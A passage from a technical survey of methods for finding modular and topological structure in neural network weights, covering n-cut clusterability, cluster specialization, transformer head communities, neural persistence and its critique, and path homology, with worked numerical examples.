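Training alone did not produce clusters. When Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing, and their n-cuts after pruning matched those of their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 noise images, networks without dropout memorized every label, and all ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. Some of the structure therefore comes with fitting the data, even when the data contain no pattern.

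Clusters may form when a task has parts that a network can compute separately. The researchers tested this by squeezing two images side by side into one. In one version, both images belonged to the same class, which was the answer. In the other, the classes were independent and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process each half separately before combining them. After pruning, the MNIST networks that had to add had n-cuts 0.72 below those of their shuffles, compared with 0.11 for the others. On Fashion-MNIST, the gaps were 0.41 for the adding networks and 0.35 for the others, but the adding networks had the higher absolute n-cut. A version for convolutional networks, with the two images in separate colour channels, showed a modest effect in the same direction, but none of the pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles.

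Another task gave stronger support. The networks received two numbers and had to compute 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms, such as x²y. The pruned networks had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffles. But mixing digits with pictures of vertical lines did not produce the extra clustering the researchers would expect if different regions handled different kinds of image. The n-cut was 7.96, between the values for lines alone (7.36) and digits alone (8.88).

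*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, used four clusters and 320 shuffles. It reported a failure that the 2021 paper omits. Of ten MLPs trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images without dropout, only one was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles. The evidence about learning was also less clear. After 1,000 passes through unlearnable noise, four of 20 networks were still more clusterable than every shuffle, compared with none in the 2021 version. The later paper also replaces "modularity" with "clusterability", a better term because neither n-cut nor shuffling shows that a cluster has a function.

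### Whether a cluster has a job

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters of neurons had a function. They divided each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet models. They then switched off the neurons in each cluster that lay in a single layer and measured the loss of accuracy. They did the same to 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

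They report two numbers, which can disagree. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p, where p is close to 0 for a cluster that does more damage than its random rivals. It is about 0.98 if clusters rank like random groups, and higher if unusually many rank near the top. The effect measure describes the average cluster. It averages 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from the cluster and μ is the mean damage from its random rivals, so 1 means no difference. For clusters found from the weights of the whole network, the results were:

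| Network | Fisher statistic, damage | Effect measure, damage | Fisher statistic, uneven damage across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

In every network, more clusters than expected were unusually important. But in three of the five networks, the average cluster was less important than a random group. The method finds some important groups along with many unimportant ones. Hod and colleagues therefore recommend it for screening groups to study further.

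The last column shows whether a cluster is especially important for particular classes, such as trucks or the digit 7. Damaging such a cluster should impair recognition of some classes far more than others. There was little sign of this except in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, and even in that network, damaging the average cluster affected the classes more uniformly than damaging a random group did.

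Hod and colleagues also generated images to excite all the neurons in a cluster. Clusters tended to respond more strongly to such an image than random groups did, which suggests that their neurons detect related things. The difference was modest for weight-based clusters. The highest effect measure was 1.10, equivalent to a response roughly 20% stronger, for a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet and clustered one layer at a time.

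The random groups in these comparisons match a cluster's size and layer, but not the strength of its neurons' connections. If spectral clustering sometimes groups neurons with strong connections, removing them would do more damage than removing a random group, whether or not they worked together.

*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) combines the two lines of work. It clusters the neurons, then measures how good the division is and how specialized the clusters are. It concludes that image classifiers up to ImageNet scale are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The results from 2021 support a more modest claim, that the arrangement of weights often differs detectably from chance and that some of the clusters matter.

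### Transformers

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, looked for clusters one weight matrix at a time. They paired each cluster of a layer's inputs with a cluster of its outputs and computed the share of the squared weights that lies within the pairs. In the small layer above, the natural split scores 0.99, because squaring makes the large weights count for more. Random assignment to k clusters scores about 1/k.

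An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.6 with two clusters, where random assignment gives 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, gave similar results. Spectral clustering doesn't try every division, so it may have missed better ones.

A single matrix also leaves out the long-range connections through a transformer's residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) includes them by comparing what one component writes to the stream with what another reads from it. If W is the writer's matrix and R the reader's, their coupling is ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the earlier example, one neuron wrote (1, 0.5) and another read with weights (0.4, −0.2), so the virtual weight between them was 0.3. Their coupling is 0.3 / (1.118 × 0.447) = 0.6. Doubling either neuron's weights would double the virtual weight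 but leave the coupling unchanged.

Wang built a graph of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2, keeping 1,051 of 28,512 possible edges. To be kept, an edge had to be unusually strong for its type and the number of layers it crossed. The Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to raise Q, divided the graph into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's 12 layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

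Louvain returns communities for almost any graph, so the more important evidence comes from disabling this one. Wang gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads in this community at their average values removed 94.7% of this improvement. Doing the same to random sets of 30 heads, matched by layer, typically removed 1.9%.

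The five induction heads account for much of that contrast, since freezing them alone removed 60.8%. Freezing the other 25 heads as well raised the loss to 94.7%, although each had little effect by itself. Wang interprets this as redundancy that tests of single heads miss. A stricter test of that interpretation would compare the community with the five induction heads plus 25 random heads. The experiment also covers only one community, chosen because its function was already known, so the functions of the other four remain unknown.

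Still, this is better evidence of a functional module than the image classifiers provided, because Wang found the community from weights alone and it accounts for nearly all of a specific ability. The result also held in larger models, up to Pythia-2.8B, though there the community can include more than half of the heads in a layer.

### Training networks to be modular

If ordinary training gives only weak modules, one can try to strengthen them by penalizing the smallest eigenvalues from spectral clustering. In the small layer, the second eigenvalue was 0.2 when the network split easily and 1 when it did not, so the penalty should make a network easier to split. Filan and colleagues used this approach, first standardizing each neuron's incoming weights to remove the effect of rescaling.

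Filan and colleagues tried the penalty on small MLPs that classified shrunken MNIST digits. After pruning, the average n-cut was 5.51 with the penalty and 7.11 without it, and seven of ten penalized networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. They describe the penalized networks as more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, but the relative claim fails without pruning, where the penalized networks had an average n-cut of 8.93, worse than the 8.14 of their shuffles.

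A method that needed less computation worked better on MLPs. Before training, the researchers randomly assigned each middle-layer neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between differently tagged neurons by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, then trained the networks as usual. On MNIST, the pruned networks reached an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled versions of the same networks, with no loss of accuracy. The method had little effect on convolutional networks.

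Because the tags were random, those clusters initially had no relation to digits. A network can evidently have clear modules and perform well even if the modules don't match any division in its task.

Golechha and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They arbitrarily chose four equal blocks of neurons and rewarded the network during training for keeping its weights inside them. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap round, as on a clock) with every component completely divided. They also used the same kind of reward to fine-tune GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text and Gemma on chemistry questions.

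The blocks did not become more specialized than those of ordinary models. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but blocks in a network trained without the reward also specialized in particular classes. In Gemma, blocks hardly specialized in either version, and the ordinary model performed better on the chemistry questions. However, Golechha and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 circuits became smaller, which could make them easier to study.

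Other methods encourage modules to form without specifying them beforehand. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) assigns neurons positions in an imaginary space and penalizes long connections. This extends a brain-inspired method to reinforcement learning. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) derives a penalty from the effect of noisy neurons. The penalty produces modular connections only when there is enough training data.

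*EMO* (2026) trains a mixture-of-experts language model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks called experts, and makes all the tokens in a document share one pool of experts. As a result, groups of experts specialized in subject areas, and such a group still worked well with most of the other experts removed. The full model performed as well as a standard mixture of experts. These modules come from the routing of tokens, so an n-cut of the weight graph might not reveal them.

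## Measuring how a layer connects as weaker weights are admitted

A filtration of the weight graph doesn't require the analyst to choose a number of groups, as an n-cut does. Neural persistence summarizes each layer's filtration in a single number. Bastian Rieck, Matteo Togninalli and colleagues introduced it in *Neural Persistence* as a measure of a network's structural complexity that requires no input data, and proposed using it to decide when to stop training. In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) found that in most layers neural persistence carries little information beyond the variance of the weights.

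### Six weights, four mergers

The score for one layer takes four steps:

1. Divide every absolute weight by the largest absolute weight in the whole network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.
2. Start with the layer's input and output neurons and no edges. Every neuron is a separate component, with a birth value of 1.
3. Add the edges from strongest to weakest. Whenever an edge of weight w joins two components, record a death at w. Ignore an edge if its two ends already connect through other neurons.
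4. Subtract each w from 1 to get the persistence of that merger, and combine the results with the p-norm, (Σ (1 − w)ᵖ)^(1/p). For p = 2, the usual choice, this is the square root of the sum of squares.

Suppose inputs J and K feed outputs X, Y and Z, and the largest weight in the network is 1.0. The table shows three ways to arrange the same six weights.

| Layer | J to X, Y, Z | K to X, Y, Z | Weights at the mergers | Score (p = 2) |
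|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant input | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.735 |
| One weak output | 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.831 |
| Two modules | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.735 |

In the layer with a dominant input, J connects to X at 1.0, to Y at 0.9 and to Z at 0.8. K joins them at 0.3 through its edge to X. All five neurons are then connected, so the edges of weight 0.2 and 0.1 cause no further mergers. The mergers have persistence 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the score is √(0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49) = 0.735.

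In the layer with a weak output, K joins at 0.8. The next edge, K–Y at 0.3, merges nothing because K already connects to Y through X and J. Z joins last, at 0.2, which gives √(0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.64) = 0.831. The six weights are the same as before, so the difference of about 0.1 comes entirely from their arrangement.

The last layer has two modules, J with X and K with Y and Z, and this division has an n-cut of 0.38. In the layer where one input dominates, no division into two groups has an n-cut below 0.96. Yet the two layers have the same neural persistence, because their components merge at the same weights. Neural persistence depends on how late components merge, regardless of what they merge with, so it can't measure modularity.

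The four edges that cause mergers connect all five neurons without forming a loop, which makes them a spanning tree. This tree has the largest total weight of any spanning tree in the graph. Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to find a maximum spanning tree, follows the same steps. It takes the edges from strongest to weakest and skips any that would close a loop. Computing neural persistence therefore means finding this tree and reading off its weights. *Non-negative Matrix Factorisation with Topological Regularisation* (2026) shows that this holds even when ties allow several maximum spanning trees, since they all give the same sum.

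A tree that connects n inputs to m outputs has n + m − 1 edges. A layer of 650 neurons that takes a 784-pixel image as input has 509,600 weights, but only 1,433 of them, fewer than three in a thousand, enter the sum. The calculation is fast because most of its time is spent sorting the weights.

Published scores differ in how they treat the last component and how they adjust for layer size. One component remains after the last merger and never dies, but Girrbach and colleagues treat it as dying at 0. This adds 1 under the root and turns 0.735 and 0.831 into 1.241 and 1.300. Rieck and colleagues divide the score by an upper bound so that layers of different sizes can be compared. The bound is the range of the layer's weights times (number of neurons − 1)^(1/p). Here that is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the scores without the added 1 become 0.41 and 0.46. Girrbach and colleagues leave out the range and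 divide their scores by 2, which gives 0.62 and 0.65. The score for a whole network is the average over its layers.

Dividing by the largest weight removes the effect of doubling every weight in the network, but not the effect of rescaling a single ReLU neuron. Suppose such a rescaling doubles the weights into X in the layer with a dominant input. The largest weight becomes 2.0, and after division the rows are (1.0, 0.45, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.05). The score rises from 0.735 to 1.07, although the network still computes the same function.

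### Dropout, batch normalization and early stopping

Rieck and colleagues first studied perceptrons, networks with no middle layer. Over 100 runs of each kind, perceptrons trained on MNIST had clearly different scores from tables of random weights. Perceptrons whose training had gone wrong looked much like tables of normally distributed random numbers. In another test, the score distinguished perceptrons that reached about 91% accuracy from deliberately badly trained ones that reached 38% to 65%, but the clustering coefficient did not. This is a weak comparison, because the ordinary clustering coefficient is zero in any layered graph.

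Rieck and colleagues then trained networks with two middle layers of 650 neurons on MNIST, using 50 networks for each of three settings. Batch normalization raised the normalized score a little, and dropout raised it more. Accuracy on new images followed a similar trend. They suggest that dropout makes parts of the network train independently, which makes each layer more redundant and changes its structure. They took the result as a sign that the score reflects good practice in training.

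A high score doesn't mean that a network is accurate. In an appendix, Rieck and colleagues gave some small networks a few large starting weights among many tiny ones. Before any training, these networks had a normalized score of 0.90, compared with 0.38 for networks with the usual random start, and both kinds had chance-level accuracy. After training on Fashion-MNIST, networks that started with high scores and finished between 0.90 and 0.95 had accuracies from 10% to 86%. The researchers found no correlation between score and accuracy, so they used changes in the score instead of its level.

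Their main application was early stopping. A network that trains for too long can start to fit accidental features of its training examples. The usual remedy is to set some labelled examples aside as a validation set and stop when the error on them, the validation loss, no longer falls. Rieck and colleagues instead stop when the network's average score hasn't risen for a certain number of epochs (passes through the training data), called the patience. A second setting, the burn-in, is the number of epochs to wait before monitoring begins.

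On Fashion-MNIST, they tried 625 combinations of patience and burn-in, with 100 training runs. On average, their rule stopped 0.53 epochs earlier than validation loss and lost 0.08 percentage points of accuracy. The results elsewhere were less even:

- On CIFAR-10, which these plain networks struggled to learn, some combinations gained almost 10 points of accuracy, while others trained up to 15 epochs longer.
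- On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, most combinations stopped up to two epochs earlier with slightly higher accuracy, but one that allowed no burn-in and a patience of 1 lost 21 points.
- When the researchers monitored a convolutional layer, the rule cost up to 4 points of accuracy, and no combination both stopped early and improved accuracy.

A stopping rule that needs no validation set should help most when labelled examples are scarce, because all of them can be used for training. Rieck and colleagues tested this by shrinking the training set and by scrambling some of the labels. With few examples, networks trained for longer under their rule than under one based on validation loss, and reached slightly better accuracy. With most labels scrambled, the validation-loss rule stopped training late or never, and the networks overfitted, while the new rule remained stable. But a rule based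 on training loss, the error on the training examples, gave similar accuracy with less training, except on the smallest training sets. Rieck and colleagues advise against that rule because it also depends on how many examples the network processes at each step.

They also tried one simple alternative, the p-norm of all the weights, but it never triggered. They concluded that neural persistence captures information otherwise hidden in the weights. One failed alternative is weak evidence for that, and Girrbach and colleagues later found a simple statistic that did work.

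### Bounds from rows and columns

Girrbach and colleagues started from the fact that the tree always contains each neuron's strongest edge. The neuron has no connections before that edge is added, so adding it must merge two separate components. In a table of the weights with a row for each input and a column for each output, these edges are the largest entry in each row and the largest in each column.

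The lower bound on the score uses one such maximum for each neuron:

L = (Σ over all neurons (1 − strongest weight at that neuron)ᵖ)^(1/p).

This works because one can pair each neuron except one with a different tree edge that touches it, and that edge can't be stronger than the neuron's strongest edge. The added 1 covers the remaining neuron. For the upper bound, the row and column maxima are used for as many tree weights as possible, and setting the rest to 0 makes the score as large as it can be.

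When J dominates, the strongest edges at the five neurons have weights 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and J and X share the edge of weight 1.0. These four edges make up the whole tree, so the upper bound equals the true score of 1.241. In the layer with two modules, the strongest edges have weights 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, because the edge of weight 0.3 that joins the modules isn't the strongest at either end. The true score is still 1.241, but the lower bound is 0.24 and the upper bound is 1.43.

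Large layers usually resemble the case where the maxima determine nearly everything. In 10,000 simulated tables with 50 to 500 rows and columns, the lower bound was within about 1% of the true score on average, though it was occasionally far off. The upper bound was 13% off on average and was tighter when large weights were concentrated in a few rows or columns.

The score therefore depends mostly on the variance of a layer's normalized weights and on how concentrated the large weights are in a few neurons. In trained networks, most normalized weights are close to 0 and a few are large. In such distributions, a lower variance tends to go with a lower average and smaller maxima, so neurons join later and the score rises. If a few neurons have most of the large weights, the rest have only weak connections and also join late. In a further simulation, the logarithm of the variance and a measure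 of concentration together accounted for about 89% of the variation in the score.

### Shuffling the weights

Shuffling a layer's weights can change their concentration but not their variance, so it separates the two. Girrbach and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten letters and digits. They used two, three or four layers of weights, four widths and two activation functions, and trained 20 networks for each combination. They also trained 20 perceptrons on each dataset.

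Shuffling the weights in the perceptrons changed the score by much more than 0.02, the usual limit of the variation between seeds, so the arrangement of those weights clearly mattered. This makes sense because each weight in a perceptron belongs to one pixel, and some pixels are far more informative than others.

For the deeper networks, Girrbach and colleagues ran 216 Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, one for each layer in each combination of settings, to check whether the scores before and after shuffling could plausibly come from the same distribution. They found a difference in 60 of the 72 tests on layers that read the pixels (21 of 24 on EMNIST, 20 of 24 on MNIST and 19 of 24 on Fashion-MNIST) and in none of the 144 tests on later layers.

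The test is not very sensitive. With a threshold of 5%, about seven of the 144 tests should come out positive by chance, but none did, probably because the samples are matched. Each shuffled layer has the same weights as a real one, so the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but the test treats them as independent. Comparing each layer with many shuffles of itself, as Filan and colleagues did for n-cut, might reveal smaller effects. They would be very small, since shuffling a later layer usually changed its score by less than 0.02.

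The tests also don't rule out every kind of structure in later layers. The layer with two modules and the layer with a dominant input have identical scores, so neural persistence would miss a shuffle that turned one into the other. It also treats each layer separately. When Filan and colleagues shuffled whole networks, they also destroyed the match between a neuron's incoming and outgoing connections. N-cut can detect that match, but a score for one layer can't.

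### How much the variance explains

If the arrangement of the weights has no detectable effect, only their distribution can explain the score. In the perceptrons, the logarithm of the variance of the normalized weights accounted for about 99% of the variation in neural persistence between runs on the same dataset. For deeper networks, Girrbach and colleagues fitted a separate line to the 20 runs of each design on each dataset, and the variance explained between 93% and almost 100% of the variation in each fit.

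These fits compare runs of the same design, and the fitted line differs between designs. The score also tends to fall as layers get larger, even after normalization.

Some of the close fit may come from dividing by the largest weight, which affects both quantities. If one run ends with an unusually large weight, all its other normalized weights shrink, so the variance falls and the score rises. For example, doubling the weights into X lowered the variance from 0.129 to 0.097 and raised the score from 0.735 to 1.07. If so, the score would be even less informative about structure, because a single weight could account for much of the difference between two runs.

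Girrbach and colleagues also repeated the experiment with dropout and batch normalization, training 30 networks for each setting. On MNIST they reproduced the original result, but the variance separated the three kinds of network just as well. On Fashion-MNIST neither measure separated them clearly. The researchers believe the original finding was specific to MNIST.

### Deep graph persistence

Girrbach and colleagues proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, that covers the whole network at once and depends less on the variance:

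1. In each layer, subtract the mean weight and divide by the standard deviation. Take absolute values and divide them by the largest in the network.
2. For every path from an input to an output of the network, find the weakest edge. Its weight is the strength of the path.
3. For every pair of input and output, keep the strength of the strongest path. Write these values in a table with a row for each input and a column for each output.
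4. Find the maximum spanning tree of this table and apply the formula for neural persistence, with the added 1.

Suppose the layer with a dominant input feeds two final outputs, U and V, and all the weights have already been through step 1. X, Y and Z connect to U with weights 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, and to V with weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. J can reach U through X with strength 0.4, through Y with 0.7 or through Z with 0.2, so the entry for J and U is 0.7. The entry for J and V is 0.6, through X. Both entries for K are 0.3, because no path from K can be stronger than its first edge. The tree has weights 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the score is √(1 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.49) = 1.32.

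Standardizing the layers solves a problem with the shared divisor. In the original method, a single weight of 2.0 in some other layer would halve all the normalized weights in this one and raise the layer's score from 0.735 to 1.28. After standardization, every layer has the same spread before the final division. Using paths replaces the average over separate layers with a measure of how the layers work in sequence. The size of the table doesn't depend on the width of the middle layers.

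During training, neural persistence moved with the variance in the great majority of networks, but deep graph persistence had no consistent relationship to it. Rescaling a single ReLU neuron can still change deep graph persistence, however, and its use of absolute values still hides cancellation.

### Three stopping rules with the same accuracy

Girrbach and colleagues then compared neural persistence, variance and deep graph persistence as rules for early stopping. They trained networks for up to 40 epochs and averaged the results over many settings of patience and burn-in. The table gives each rule's results relative to stopping on validation loss. A positive number of epochs means longer training, and differences in accuracy are in percentage points.

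| Dataset | Neural persistence | Variance of weights | Deep graph persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | −0.91 epochs, +0.190 | +1.43 epochs, +0.204 | −1.95 epochs, +0.189 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.68 epochs, +0.032 | +1.99 epochs, +0.050 | +0.71 epochs, +0.034 |
| MNIST | +1.76 epochs, +0.033 | +3.35 epochs, +0.034 | −0.49 epochs, +0.027 |

Training runs one or two epochs longer under the variance rule than under the neural persistence rule and ends with very slightly higher accuracy. Variance is also much easier to compute. Deep graph persistence brings no improvement, although it was designed to measure more of the network's structure. On each dataset, the accuracies under the three rules are within 0.02 percentage points of one another, a difference of at most two images in 10,000.

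A result this close suggests that this test can't distinguish a good measure of structure from a bad one. Deep graph persistence does not track the variance, yet it leads to the same accuracy. Accuracy probably changes so little late in training that any quantity that levels off at about the right time will work. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether a network's weights alone are enough to judge how well it generalizes. They then used deep graph persistence to detect shifted data, where it can use activations.

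Girrbach and colleagues also could not reproduce the original early-stopping results, even after contacting Rieck and colleagues and using their code to compute the score. They suspect the networks were trained differently. The papers report different learning rates, which control the size of each training step. Girrbach and colleagues give 0.003 and describe it as the original setting, but *Neural Persistence* lists 0.0003 for its networks with middle layers. One of the papers may contain a misprint. If not, the new networks trained with steps ten times as large, which could easily change when a score levels off.

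### Early stopping since the critique

Researchers are still looking for a stopping rule that needs no validation set, and some now use activations instead of weights. Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, build a functional graph after every epoch, with edges weighted by the absolute correlation between two neurons' activations across the training set. They set aside the graph's maximum spanning tree and sort the weights of the remaining edges, which neural persistence ignores. They then add up how much this sorted list has changed since the previous epoch, and stop training when the total no longer gets smaller.

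Wu and colleagues tested the new stopping rule on a tenth of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training data. When the validation-based rule set aside half of these images, the new rule stopped about three epochs earlier, and accuracy was 1.57 points higher on MNIST and 0.70 points higher on Fashion-MNIST. When the validation-based rule set aside only a tenth, the new rule still stopped earlier, but accuracy was 0.73 and 1.15 points lower. The accuracy difference reversed, although they describe the trends as similar. Much of the gain in the first comparison must have come from training on twice as many images.

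With the full training sets of CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, the rule gained about one point over validation loss when applied to the fully connected layers. It again had more images to train on, because using validation loss meant holding out a tenth of them. The main comparisons include functional persistence, an earlier score for graphs of similar activity, but not the variance of the weights, so they don't show whether a much simpler statistic would have done as well.

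*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* compares topological measurements with simpler ones, and its author, Mitra Varun Gogulapati, cites the critique of neural persistence as a reason for doing so. Gogulapati trained 15 networks on Fashion-MNIST, five with correct labels, five with randomly scrambled labels and five with labels scrambled again at every epoch. A classifier then predicted which kind of labels each network had been trained on, using measurements from the first five epochs. With topological summaries of the incoming weights, it was right for nine of the 15 networks, where guessing would get about five. With conventional measurements, such as the loss, the size of the weights and the distances between them, it was right for ten. With both, it was right for nine, so adding the topological summaries did not improve on the conventional measurements. A difference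 of one network is too small to show which set of measurements is better.

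## Measuring loops and higher-dimensional structure

Neural persistence leaves out every edge that closes a loop, and in a fully connected network nearly every edge does. A network with 784 inputs, 100 middle neurons and 10 outputs has 894 neurons and 79,400 edges. Connecting the neurons takes 893 edges. Each of the other 78,507 closes a new loop, and training doesn't change that number.

Researchers usually look for higher-dimensional structure in a network with a clique complex, which fills in every group of nodes that are all joined to one another. For directed graphs, they use the directed flag complex, which fills in such a group only if its nodes can be ordered so that every edge runs forward. In *Path homologies of deep feedforward networks* (2019), Chowdhury, Gebhart and colleagues proved that the directed flag complex of a fully connected layered network has one component, the ordinary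 loops and no higher-dimensional structure, because a layered graph has no triangles. *Homotopy Theoretic and Categorical Models of Neural Information Networks* (2020) calls such networks "essentially trivial" in this respect.

When edges are added from strongest to weakest, each loop appears at some threshold but never ends, because there is still nothing to fill it. The persistence diagram in dimension 1 is therefore a list of the weights outside the maximum spanning tree. The number of loops at any threshold equals the number of edges minus the number of neurons plus the number of components. If the strongest 10% of the weights connect all the neurons, there are 7,940 − 894 + 1 = 7,047 loops. If they leave 200 neurons isolated and connect the rest, there are 7,247. Rearranging the weights can change this number only by changing the number of components.

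### Edges between distant layers

Watanabe and Yamana (2021), in *Topological Measurement of Deep Neural Networks Using Persistent Homology*, created triangles by adding edges between neurons several layers apart. They divided each neuron's positive incoming weights by their total and called each connection's share its relevance. For two neurons in distant layers, the relevance is the largest product of shares along any route between them. Two neurons get an edge when their relevance reaches a threshold.

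Suppose an input I supplies 0.6 of the positive weight into neuron M and 0.8 of the positive weight into neuron N, and M and N each supply half of the positive weight into output O. The route from I to O has relevance 0.3 through M and 0.4 through N, so the edge I–O gets the larger value, 0.4. When the threshold falls to 0.5, the four direct edges form the loop I–M–O–N. At 0.4, the edge I–O appears and divides the loop into two triangles, which fill immediately. The loop therefore lasts from 0.5 to 0.4. This construction ignores negative weights and biases, so the complex misses any neuron that works by suppressing another.

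Watanabe and Yamana lowered the threshold in 64 steps, from 1 to about one ten-millionth. They trained networks with ten outputs on anything from ten classes down to one and counted the short-lived loops, which filled within five steps of appearing. On CIFAR-10, they analysed only the fully connected layers at the end of a convolutional network. The averages over ten runs were:

| Classes in training | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
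|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 96 | 209 | 332 | 131 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller layers | 0 | 11 | 78 | 142 | 158 | 36 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger layers | 0 | 115 | 375 | 380 | 764 | 581 | 0 |

The short-lived loops seem to come from outputs the network doesn't need. A network with five outputs for five digits had none, while a network with 20 outputs for ten digits had some. Watanabe and Yamana suggest using these loops as a warning sign of too little data. But a network trained on one class has no short-lived loops even though nine of its outputs are idle, and a network trained on all ten classes has none either. They attribute the one-class result to the ease of the task, but it means a count of zero is ambiguous. The counts also varied between seeds, from 137 to 528 for five digits.

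The total number of loops mostly reflects layer size. The larger CIFAR-10 layers had about nine times as many loops as the smaller ones and 8.6 times as many weights. Watanabe and Yamana did not analyse untrained networks, so these totals don't show how many loops depend on learning.

### Paths that follow the direction of the network

Path homology builds its pieces from directed paths instead of cliques, so it needs no extra edges. Suppose A feeds B and C, which both feed D. These connections form a loop in the undirected graph, but path homology counts it as filled because both routes run from A to D. It also fills a loop between two neighbouring layers if some neuron in the following layer receives connections from both of the loop's neurons in the later of the two layers.

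In a fully connected network, only structures that run through every layer survive. Each basic structure consists of two neurons from each layer and all the directed routes through them. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the number of independent structures is the product of the layer widths after subtracting 1 from each. For the 784-100-10 network, that is 783 × 99 × 9 = 697,653, all in dimension 2. With another layer, they would all be in dimension 3. Because the count depends only on the layer widths, training can affect it only after some of the weights are removed.

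Chowdhury and colleagues tried this on a network with layers of 4, 10 and 3 neurons that classifies iris flowers. It starts with 3 × 9 × 2 = 54 structures in dimension 2. As they removed weights, weakest first, this number fell gradually and some loops appeared temporarily in dimension 1. The pattern was similar across ten random starts. They hoped that applying path homology to a few neighbouring layers at a time might identify subnetworks with particular functions. They showed no untrained or shuffled network for comparison, and removing edges from any network of this shape might produce a similar pattern.

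### A circle of image filters

In a point cloud, a loop is a ring of vectors that each resemble their neighbours, rather than a circuit. For example, let X be the 3 × 3 slice of a convolutional filter that detects vertical edges, with columns −1, 0 and 1, and let Y be the horizontal-edge slice, with rows −1, 0 and 1. The slice cos θ · X + sin θ · Y responds to edges at an angle that depends on θ. As θ goes from 0° to 360°, the slice starts at X and returns to it, so these slices form a circle in the nine-dimensional space of all 3 × 3 slices.

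Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, found that trained networks often learn this circle. They subtracted the mean from each slice, rescaled it to a standard size, and kept only the slices closest to their k-th nearest neighbour (such as the 200th), which are those in the densest regions. For 100 networks trained on MNIST, they kept the densest 30% of the 6,400 first-layer slices. Persistent homology showed one component and one long-lasting loop, and the average slices around the loop were edge detectors at steadily changing angles.

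The circle was clear in only some layers. It was very weak in the second layer of the MNIST networks. In networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, it appeared in the first layer after 400 training steps but had broken up by step 500, and the first layer of the well-trained networks had clusters instead. The second layer developed a circle. In VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, the circle was the main structure in layers 2 to 12. The first layer had only 192 slices, too few to show anything.

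The result also depends on how many slices the analyst keeps. In networks trained on colour images, the densest 14% of the first-layer slices formed one circle, while the densest 35% formed three intersecting circles. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson had reason to expect both shapes, because earlier work had found them in small patches of natural photographs.

To test whether the circle was useful, they also fixed the first layer of some MNIST networks to evenly spaced slices from an ideal circle, trained the remaining layers and tested the networks on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy was 28%, compared with 12% for a fixed layer of random slices, 11% for ordinary training and about 10% for guessing. This shows that a good set of edge detectors helps a network transfer to new images, but not that the circle itself matters, because they tested no network with edge detectors arranged differently.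 *Topological Deep Learning* (2021) turned the idea into a type of layer whose slices stay fixed on the circle, or on a related surface called the Klein bottle, throughout training.

### Does data become simpler from layer to layer?

The points can be inputs instead of weights. Each layer turns an input into a list of activations, so a set of inputs produces one point cloud per layer. In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) concluded that networks work by simplifying the topology of these clouds. In their simplest experiment, a network classified points as lying either in one of nine disks or in the area around them. The disks have β₀ = 9, and the surrounding area has β₁ = 9.

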